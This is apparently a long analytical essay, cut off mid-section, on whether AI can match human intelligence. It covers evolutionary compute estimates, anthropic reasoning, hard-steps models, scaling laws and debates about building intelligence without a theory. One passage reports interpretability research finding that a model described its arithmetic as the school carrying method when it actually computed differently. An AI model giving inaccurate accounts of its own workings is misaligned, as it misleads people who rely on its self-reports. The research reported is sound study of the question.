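Shulman and Bostrom leave out evolution before nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago, because engineers with electric power don't have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. They count neurons rather than animals because they assume that testing a design means simulating a brain while it develops and learns.

There are about 10^19 insects alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, insects would have 10^24 neurons between them. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming they had fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

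To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer has to run a billion times faster than life did. Simulating 10^25 neurons at that speed takes 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 times as much computation per second as simulating one neuron in real time. The table shows the result for the kinds of model neuron that Shulman and Bostrom mention.

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole replay |
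|---|---|---|
| Simplified model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Realistic neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. At that figure, a computer would have to simulate a neuron with one operation every 17 minutes. Dividing by the same factor of 1,000 twice would produce this mistake.

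The correction strengthens their conclusion. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer did 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century of growth would multiply the supercomputer's speed by 10^15 and just reach 10^31 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years.

These figures are rates, but people usually measure the training of an AI system in total operations. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so 10^34 FLOP/s for a year comes to about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. Ajeya Cotra reached nearly the same total in a 2020 forecast of AI progress. She assumed 10^21 animals alive at a time, each with a brain like a nematode worm's that does the equivalent of 10^4 operations a second, over 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^41 FLOP. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on her forecast, incorrectly gives her figure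 as 10^45.

In mid-2026, the research group Epoch AI listed Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's total for evolution, 10^41 FLOP, is 200 trillion times as large. In theory, NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt data centre, at 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, could train Grok 4 in 36 days, but it would need 20 trillion years to reach Cotra's total.

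Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre at the time could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, more than twenty times a month. Epoch AI expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. It also found that the computing used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a training run would reach 10^41 FLOP in about twenty years.

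Present hardware would need too much power to replay evolution in a year. At the efficiency of NVIDIA's design, the required 10^34 FLOP/s would take about 6 × 10^21 watts, more than 30,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Spreading the replay over a thousand years would still take more than thirty times the power of that sunlight. Engineers would therefore need far more efficient chips or a far less wasteful search.

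### How much of evolution's work was waste

Engineers could probably avoid much of the work evolution did, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and intelligence often doesn't. A larger brain needs more food and takes longer to mature. Animals that usually die young have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Much selection was driven by other competition, such as that between immune systems and parasites. The same fatal mutations kept occurring, and populations got stuck with designs that no small change could improve. Someone running a genetic algorithm could select for reasoning alone, using gradually harder tests. Each test might also take far less computation than simulating an animal's whole life.

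Shulman and Bostrom are sure that such savings exist but not how large they are, suggesting they could be 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. The gap between Cotra's total and the computation used to train Grok 4 is about 14 powers of ten, so savings of 5 or 10 would be too small to close it, while 25 would be far more than enough.

One reason the figure could be too low is that animals had a real world to live in, whereas a computer has to simulate one. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) collects critics' estimates of how much computation this would take. One estimate is between 5 × 10^27 and at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible beside 10^41. Another, based on simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, is 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt themselves started with the energy the Earth has received from the Sun, converted it into computation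 at the efficiency of a human brain or body, and got upper limits of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP.

The figure of 10^60 is the least convincing, because learning to reason seems unlikely to depend on the position of every molecule in the sea. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Still, the estimates differ by a factor of 10^20, so they don't establish how much computation parity will require.

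Recent AI systems give some reason to think that developing an ability can take far less computation than evolution used. By Cotra's figures, all the animals alive at a given time do about 10^25 operations a second, so Grok 4's training involved about as much computation as fifty seconds of evolution. Nothing noticeable evolves in fifty seconds, yet the training produced a system that can write computer programs. Gradient descent evidently finds at least some abilities far more efficiently than evolution does. But Grok 4 learned from human writing, an advantage evolution did not have.

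Methods are improving too. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Epoch AI's data show training becoming about three times as efficient every year, whereas Cotra had expected a yearly gain of about 30 per cent. This makes a literal rerun of evolution less important. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the argument from evolutionary algorithms would succeed. Engineers have since found better ways to search, which supports the argument from problem difficulty instead.

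Both arguments still assume that evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky. If it produces human-level intelligence on only one planet in a million, engineers who copied its methods might have to simulate a million planets, which would raise the computation required from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt list a correction of up to this size among the criticisms of Cotra's estimate.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

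The fact that human-level intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't show that evolution needed little luck to produce it, because people could not have found themselves on a planet where it failed to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom compare a scenario in which most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one in which only one in 10^1000 does. In both, every civilisation that looks into its own history will discover that intelligence evolved on its planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places with observers in them can be observed from within. Similarly, a reporter who interviewed only lottery winners couldn't work out the odds of winning from how many of them had won.

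In his slides, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it. Sonar did evolve on Earth, so people can reasonably infer that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. The same inference about intelligence is suspect, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no observers. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the origin of life. Life appeared within a few hundred million years of the Earth becoming habitable, but this may not show that life starts easily. If later steps towards observers usually take longer than a planet stays habitable, observers will find themselves only where the whole sequence happened to go quickly.

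### Two ways to reason about it

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with an example they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. The people know all this but can't see or talk to one another. One of them discovers that she is in room 7. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

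According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers in her "reference class", which here means everyone God created. Before she sees her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, she was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, she had only a 1 in 100 chance. After seeing the number, she should consider heads 100 times as likely as tails, which gives heads a probability of 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

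Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence is also evidence that many observers exist. Before she sees her number, she should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that she is in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by the same factor. The two effects cancel, so she should give heads a probability of one half.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, if the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, human existence alone is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, because all such beings live on planets where it evolved, however rare those planets are. But they can still learn from things that their existence didn't require. Suppose sonar evolves on either 1 per cent of planets with observers or all of them, and the two possibilities seem equally likely at first. Finding sonar on Earth then makes the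 second 100 times as likely as the first.

The Self-Indication Assumption, by contrast, strongly favours easy evolution, because there would be vastly more observers in humanity's position if intelligence evolved easily. Under this assumption, someone who started out undecided between Shulman and Bostrom's two possibilities should consider easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely. Biological evidence favouring hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. However, humans evolved late in the Earth's habitable life and see no aliens, so intelligence can't evolve so easily that too many civilisations arise early and spread. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the assumption allows the evolution of intelligence to be somewhat harder than once per solar system, but not hopelessly hard.

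This rescues the evolutionary argument, but the same reasoning implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like them has to become certain of it. Some defenders of the assumption accept such results. Others have reason to be suspicious of settling a question about the evolution of brains with almost no information about brains. The evidence from biology matters much more under the Self-Sampling Assumption.

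### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers are guaranteed to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but not that it evolved anywhere else. Convergent evolution, in which separate lines of animals independently acquire the same ability, is therefore good evidence that the ability isn't extremely hard to evolve.

The last ancestor that humans share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny, wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have, and they can remember, use tools and signal to one another visually. The crow and human lines split about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook, without training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from the human line about 100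 million years ago, are another example of intelligence that evolved independently. Moravec made a similar argument from molluscs in 1976, but Shulman and Bostrom also explain why evidence of this kind survives the selection effect.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss several limits to this evidence. An octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution could not easily have developed further, just as programmers can't easily turn a chess program into a scientist. Octopuses and humans may also both depend on an unlikely trait they inherited from a common ancestor. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that were already present in a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once. If early neurons had some rare property that made large, clever brains possible, every intelligent animal on Earth would have benefited from it.

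Shared luck of this kind would be a problem for engineers only if their artificial neurons lacked the same property. A more serious limit of the evidence from convergent evolution is that, although evolution reached the level of a crow or an octopus several times, the step from there to technological civilisation happened only once.

The fact that only humans have built a technological civilisation is weaker evidence that the ability is hard to evolve than it seems. Human technology has caused mass extinctions, and humans are the only surviving species in their group of apes. If the first species to build a civilisation usually prevents a second from evolving, most civilisations will be the only one on their planet even if the ability is easy to evolve.

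### The number of lucky steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligent life is rare. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion more. The time that evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star, so it could be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, humans should have evolved when the Earth was young. If it is far longer, most planets become uninhabitable before intelligent life evolves, and on the few where it evolves in time, it probably does so late. Since humans evolved late, Carter concluded that the typical time is far longer.

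He attributed the rarity to a few "hard steps", which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as essential steps that were "against the odds within the allowed time". His original candidates were the origin of the genetic code and the final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

In the model, each hard step has a small, constant chance of happening each year, and the steps have to happen in order. The chance of completing n steps in time t is then proportional to t^n. Among planets that complete all n steps within their habitable period, the share that do so by fraction f of that period is therefore f^n. Humans arrived about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, so f is about 0.8.

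| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

If human intelligence had depended on a hundred separate improbable steps, humans would almost certainly have appeared much closer to the end of the period in which Earth can support life. Shulman thinks there were probably no more than seven such steps, and no more than one since the first primates. It is therefore very unlikely that the brain is the product of hundreds of improbable inventions that engineers would have to repeat.

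The same reasoning reveals almost nothing about how hard each step was. Robin Hanson explained why with the example of a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Most burglars fail, and people hear only about those who succeed. In one successful attempt, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The last three locks look almost equally hard, although the fifth normally takes 100 times as long as the third. A lock that normally took a million years would look much the same. So even if there was only one hard step on the way to the human brain, it could have been almost impossibly hard.

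The model also assumes that nothing ever undoes a step, although mass extinctions might. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the model would then underestimate the number of steps, but calculate that plausible rates of catastrophe would make little difference.

### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), who include a geobiologist and two astrophysicists, have challenged the idea behind the model. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they propose that there may have been no hard steps at all. *Science Advances* published the paper in February 2025, as Smithsonian Magazine reported.

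Mills and colleagues consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. People think these were improbable mainly because each appears to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for that. Some steps may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lines dying out. In other cases, the first success may have prevented a second by occupying the available living space or changing the environment. For example, oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the conditions in which life first formed.

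One of their examples shows how easily biologists can mistake a repeated event for a unique one. More than a billion years ago, a complex cell took in a bacterium that could photosynthesise, and algae and plants descend from the result. Biologists long treated this event as unique, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists today would probably not know that it had happened twice.

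Mills and colleagues also explain why humans arrived late without assuming that evolution was unlikely to produce them. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the Earth's history. Carter had found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed humans so long, but a shortage of oxygen would have done so. Engineers don't have to wait for an atmosphere to form, so this kind of delay is no obstacle to AI.

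They say that they have not disproved the hard-steps model. In a reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson maintains that roughly three to nine hard steps in sequence explain the history of life reasonably well. Telescopes may eventually help decide the matter. If many Earth-like planets turn out to have oxygen-rich atmospheres, neither life nor photosynthesis can be very improbable, though this would not test how improbable the step from apes to engineers was.

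Mills and colleagues rely on animal studies for that step. Other species also use tools, solve problems and pass on learned behaviour, and Mills and colleagues doubt that any single trait explains human technology. They add that other human relatives, such as Neanderthals, may have had human-like intelligence before modern humans displaced them. But Neanderthals shared nearly all of their evolutionary history with modern humans, so they would have benefited from most of the same lucky events.

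The two models agree more about recent evolution than about the distant past. Suppose that human intelligence could begin to evolve from early land animals only once there was enough oxygen, 400 million years ago, and that the Earth will stay habitable for another 1.1 billion years. Humans would then have arrived 27 per cent of the way through the available time. Among planets where human-level intelligence evolves in time, 27 per cent would reach it this early if that period included one hard step, but only 2 per cent would if it included three. So if Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen, it is even less likely that the evolution of clever animals required a long series of lucky accidents.

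### What could still be hard

Shulman's slides list three possibilities that remain under the Self-Sampling Assumption. Evolution may reach human-level intelligence easily once simple animals exist. The earliest nervous systems may have had a lucky design that later evolution could enlarge and improve. Or there may be a hard step between humans and animals such as monkeys, crows and octopuses.

If evolution was lucky in the design of early neurons, engineers need a design that improves as they enlarge it. They don't have to wait for one to arise by accident, but they could still choose a poor one. Shulman and Bostrom describe how a poor type of nervous system might evolve first, occupy every niche and keep out a better one. A research field could get stuck with a poor method in a similar way, although researchers can change methods more easily than a species can change its nervous system.

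A hard evolutionary step just before humans would be a bigger problem for engineers than an earlier one, because it would be part of the ability they are trying to reproduce. Human and chimpanzee brains differ so little that many inventions are unlikely to separate them, but a single improbable one could. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses symbolic language as a candidate. If language was the obstacle, AI developers have partly avoided it by training their systems on human writing. If the obstacle was something people do without writing it down, such a system might imitate the results and still lack the ability. Humans are the only known case, so engineers will have to find out how hard the step is by searching for the ability themselves.

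## Building intelligence without a theory of it

Yudkowsky and Soares make two claims when they say that nobody needs a theory of intelligence. The first is that people can build an AI with the target ability without understanding how the ability works. The second is that people can know such an AI is coming without that understanding. The online answers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrate both claims with fire. Humans made fire before they knew any chemistry, and someone caught in a forest fire can predict that they will burn even if they know no chemistry.

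Either claim could be true without the other. Engineers searching blindly might build a machine that nobody had good reason to expect. Conversely, in 2015 Soares predicted human-equivalent AI while assuming that people would have to understand intelligence first. David Deutsch, the physicist who turned the Church-Turing thesis into a claim about nature, thinks nobody can build a generally intelligent machine without a theory that nobody yet has. But in a talk that Clifford Siskin summarised in *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Deutsch called such machines inevitable, though very hard to make and not imminent.

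If Deutsch is right, premise 3 (the claim about building) is false, but AI may still reach parity once somebody finds the theory.

### What it means to see the truck

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the arrival of AI to a truck that people can see coming without a model of its engine. But a pedestrian can see the truck getting closer, and she knows from long experience that trucks keep moving until someone brakes. The strength of the comparison depends on what evidence we have about AI in place of this knowledge.

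The best substitute for watching the truck get closer is the record of what AI systems could do at different dates. In the online answers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that ten years earlier nobody was telling them that a chatbot might be smarter than a person. In the summer of 2025 they placed the world about halfway between AI that was clearly dumber than humans and AI that was smarter at some tasks and dumber at others. This record can't show that matter can have the whole ability, but the human brain does. Long experience of trucks is harder to replace. People have seen thousands of trucks arrive, but they know of only one species that built a technological civilisation, so they have to rely on experience with other technologies.

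The pedestrian can also judge how far away the truck is, but Yudkowsky and Soares can't judge how far AI is from matching human ability. They think it might need only a little more scale, one clever algorithm, or four more breakthroughs, and they say that nobody knows. This uncertainty hardly weakens a claim that gives no date. The lack of a theory matters more if progress could stall, as a truck could run out of fuel. Rising test scores alone can't show whether progress would stall when developers ran out of new text, but an understanding of how language models learn might.

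*Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises leading AI researchers for talking at length about a future with generally intelligent machines but hardly at all about how anyone will build them. It quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on "systems that don't exist, that we don't know how to build". This is a fair criticism of anyone who confidently names a date. It is weaker against a forecast that such machines will arrive eventually, unless predicting an invention always requires knowing its design.

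Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, challenge the evidence instead. They argue that prominent AI benchmarks are unreliable because test material leaked into the training data, some tests were badly constructed and developers tuned their systems to score well. Rising scores would then exaggerate how fast AI is approaching human ability. But leaked answers can't explain a result that nobody had reached before. For example, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture related to prime numbers.

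### How training finds abilities nobody specified

Natural selection produced human intelligence and gradient descent produced recent AI systems, though neither process understands anything. In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, another of the online answers, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people don't need to understand intelligence to produce it, whether or not understanding helps in practice. The argument is more convincing with an explanation of how training can produce an ability that nobody asked for.

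Suppose the training text for a language model contains the line "36 + 59 = 95", along with many other sums.

1. The network takes in "36 + 59 =" and gives a probability to every possible continuation. Early in training, it gives 95 almost none.
2. The training program moves every weight slightly in the direction that makes 95 more likely.
3. The program does the same for the other sums. The network could store each answer separately, but there are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and each stored answer helps with only one pair.
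4. Some weights happen to do a small part of real addition, such as working out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. This helps with 100 of the pairs, so many examples push those weights the same way.
5. Over many steps, such parts grow stronger and begin to work together. The network can then add pairs of numbers that never appeared in its training text.

No engineer wrote a rule for addition, and the program only compared predicted text with actual text. The same process pushes a model to learn anything that helps to predict writing, including grammar, geography and the likely next step in an argument. But gradient descent favours whatever reduces the error, which is sometimes a collection of memorised shortcuts. Yudkowsky and Soares suspected that GPT-5 relied on a vast number of shallow patterns where a child would use fewer and deeper ones.

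Researchers can sometimes work out afterwards what training has produced. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's AI models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers' technique gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

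Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025) that scientists might still find ChatGPT hard to understand after decades of study. The same behaviour could come from machinery in a thousand different places in the network, so there may be no short description of how it works.

This problem is older than language models. The computer designer Danny Hillis once used simulated evolution to produce programs that sorted numbers more efficiently than any he could write. In Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, an interview recorded in 2016, he says he could see every line of code but couldn't explain why the programs worked. He compares them to the nervous system of a nematode worm. Biologists know how all of its few hundred neurons connect, but can't explain how it produces the worm's behaviour. His programs are good evidence that people can build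 something that works without understanding it, though sorting has an exact test of success, unlike running a factory.

### What scaling laws predict

AI developers do have one kind of quantitative theory. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a network's error to its size and the amount of data it learns from. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this one:

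L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

- N is the number of weights.
- D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.
- L is the average error, or loss. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 every time would have a loss of 0.

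The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the network and its training text grow. With ten billion weights and a trillion tokens, they are 406.4 / 2,512 = 0.16 and 410.7 / 2,291 = 0.18, so the predicted loss is 2.03. The table repeats the calculation for larger models. It assumes the usual six operations per weight per training token.

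| Weights | Tokens | Training FLOP | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 2.03 | 13% |
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 1.86 | 16% |
| 1 trillion | 100 trillion | 6 × 10^26 | 1.77 | 17% |

Each row takes a hundred times as much computing as the one above it and removes about half of the error that can still be removed. The last row needs slightly more computing than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A company can use such a formula to forecast the loss of an expensive model from a series of cheap ones. But the constants are less certain than they look. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024, they estimated the irreducible error at 1.82 instead of 1.69.

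No term in the formula stands for intelligence, and the formula does not predict what a model with a loss of 1.77 will be able to do. A smooth fall in loss can accompany a sudden change in a test score. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit right rises gradually from 50 to 90 per cent. If a test counts only five-digit answers with every digit right, the score rises from 3 to 59 per cent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden abilities come from tests of this kind. But people who use a model often need the complete answer, so they can't work out when it will become useful from a forecast of the loss alone.

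The law also applies only to text like the text used to fit it. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes current investment in AI as a bet that superhuman AI could emerge from learning patterns in language at a large enough scale. Tenenbaum thinks there is far more to intelligence than language. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) suggests why the bet might fail. Some brain functions, such as judging one's own thinking or learning throughout life, shape what people do but are hard to work out from behaviour alone. A model trained on records of behaviour might never acquire them, and current benchmarks would mostly fail to show this.

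If they are right, the loss could fall exactly as predicted while the model still lacked parts of the target ability. Developers could train on other kinds of data, and Mineault and colleagues propose using large neuroscience datasets, which do not yet exist. Scaling laws therefore measure how quickly the loss falls under one approach to training, and whether that approach leads to human parity is a separate question.

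### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a historical case for relying on computing power in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which looks back over 70 years of AI research. He wrote that researchers kept trying to build their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress slowed, and eventually a more general method overtook these programs by using much more computing power.

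One of his examples is speech recognition. In a 1970s competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, some entrants built in what people knew about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models that relied less on human knowledge and more on computation, and the statistical models won. In chess, many researchers had tried to capture how experts understand the game, and they were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Kasparov. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In computer vision, programmers used to write programs to detect edges and simple shapes, but modern networks learn which features to detect.

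Sutton gives an economic explanation. The price of computing has fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers usually plan as if the amount available to them will stay fixed. If it did, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing grows.

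This is good evidence that engineers don't have to write down what an expert knows, but weaker evidence that they can do without any theory. Deep Blue is one of Sutton's examples of success, yet Yudkowsky and Soares note that people understand all the principles it used, because engineers wrote its code by hand. Modern vision networks still have some human insight built in. For instance, they use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole picture, because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. Sutton himself wants researchers to keep looking for good "meta-methods", general ways of discovering things.

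All four of Sutton's examples also have clear measures of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence correctly. A search needs a way to score its options, and nobody has an equally clear measure for a new institution or research programme. The lesson may hold there too, but Sutton's history doesn't cover such cases.

### How Yudkowsky's emphasis moved

Yudkowsky once fiercely criticised attempts to build AI without understanding it. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) describes his conversation with a man who thought neural networks were wonderful because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it can't be what makes a network work. He also told the man that he was "emphatically not" using neural networks himself.

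The essay lists five popular plans for making AI without a theory:

- Buy a supercomputer that does as many operations per second as a brain, and run the most advanced neural networks on it.
- Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet.
- Program in a very large number of common-sense facts.
- Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts.
- Rerun evolution on a computer.

Yudkowsky granted that duplicating a brain or rerunning evolution would work with enough time and resources, though he added that rerunning evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon or the simulation of a quintillion planets. But he objected to the habit of planning to hit the problem "with a really big rock" instead of solving it. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorised things they could do with acid and never thought of discovering atoms. He argued that, in the history of science, insight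 eventually came and made everything easier.

He made no such concession about running neural networks on a computer as powerful as a brain, the plan closest to what AI companies went on to do. One reader of the essay came closer, expecting insight to play a small part but thinking AI might also need a great deal of "parameter tweaking" that nobody understood.

By 2025 Yudkowsky was arguing that past progress in AI had required little understanding of intelligence. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, he and Soares say that attempts to understand intelligence led to years of dead ends, while researchers who found ways to "grow" AI succeeded. He had changed his mind about what was practical, since in 2008 he thought that building intelligence without understanding it would work in principle but take absurd resources. By 2025 companies were doing a version of it.

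Much of his position stayed the same. He still thinks people could understand intelligence. He and Soares infer from the versatility of human brains that there must be some regularity for scientists to discover. They still compare AI research to alchemy, and he still thinks building AI without understanding intelligence is a terrible idea. In 2008 he warned that the makers of such an AI couldn't predict that anything good would come of it, and this warning is the main subject of the 2025 book.

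His 2008 essay creates a difficulty for the claim about predicting. In it he wrote that researchers who couldn't sketch how their methods would lead to intelligence had no right to expect those methods to work. Nobody can sketch this in detail for language models either, yet he now expects AI to reach parity. He would presumably reply that he is extrapolating from results, which the earlier enthusiasts did not have, and that he no longer bets on a particular method. This is reasonable, but the results also surprised him, so he should be cautious about saying how far theory-free methods will go.

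### Deutsch's objection

Deutsch gave the best-known argument that we must understand intelligence before we can build it. He published it in the magazine Aeon, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) carried a shorter version. His principle about universal computers had convinced him that AI with human abilities must be possible. Yet he thought that, because of bad philosophy, the field had made "no progress whatever" towards it in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming such a machine than Turing would have been.

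Deutsch thinks people differ from apes, and from every existing program, because they can create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that they do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by extracting theories from experience. For years, to use his example, every calendar he saw showed a date beginning with 19, yet he was not surprised when the dates began with 20, because he had an explanation of how calendars work. If he had only extended the pattern, he would have expected 19 for ever.

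Deutsch (2019) makes the related point that Bayesian updating, the rule for changing the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, applies only to hypotheses that somebody has already thought of. Someone who wonders whether a pipe or a window is causing a damp patch can use the rule to compare those two explanations, but not to come up with a third, such as a leaking fridge.

This is why Deutsch thinks engineers can't produce the ability in the usual way, by first specifying what the program should output. The full essay, *Creative blocks*, argues that nobody can write such a specification, because anyone who could describe in advance the new explanation a machine should produce would already have that explanation. So engineers need to know how creativity works, and testing outputs won't tell them. Deutsch compares trying to build a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments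 into ideas to trying to cure infections by balancing bodily humours. He also compares hoping to create such a mind without understanding it to expecting skyscrapers to fly if people build them tall enough.

Like Soares, he infers from the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees that the answer can't be very complicated. He finds it plausible that one idea is missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

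But that argument also counts against Deutsch. If a few genetic changes gave humans their creativity, natural selection produced it without any philosophy, so a theory can't be strictly necessary for producing it. Deutsch could answer that evolution had extraordinary luck or far more time than engineers have, but then his objection depends on how much searching is needed, which nobody knows.

Deutsch's claim that the field had made no progress has also become less plausible. Even at the time, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* pointed to probabilistic graphical models as an important advance. Training by reward and error has since achieved far more than Deutsch's comparison with humours would suggest. Language models can explain why a calendar changes from 1999 to 2000, so they don't simply repeat the most common pattern. When a program proposes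 steps in a proof and a checker rejects the ones that fail, together they carry out at least a crude form of conjecture and criticism.

Deutsch's objection is stronger when it concerns choosing what to work on. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that if a program made a fortune by finding complicated trades, it would owe its success to the person who thought of looking for them. He said only a general intelligence could have had the idea that a smartphone would be good to have when most people thought it wouldn't work.

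Deutsch has also accepted a test for general intelligence. At a meeting on 24 September 2025, described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked about a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of combining quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that such a model would be convincing evidence of general intelligence if it could also explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it.

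Fourteen months later, according to VentureBeat's November 2026 account, AI systems helped produce a candidate framework for quantum gravity. This doesn't yet pass the test, because the framework is only a candidate and human researchers were still setting the agenda and supplying the initial strategies. But it suggests that machines can do much of the work Deutsch had in mind before anyone has a theory of creativity, and that choosing the problem may be among the last parts to be automated.

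### The proof that learning is intractable

Deutsch thinks the usual methods are misdirected. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) go further and offer a mathematical proof that learning from data cannot produce human-like cognition in any practical amount of time. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so they don't claim that human-like AI is impossible in principle.

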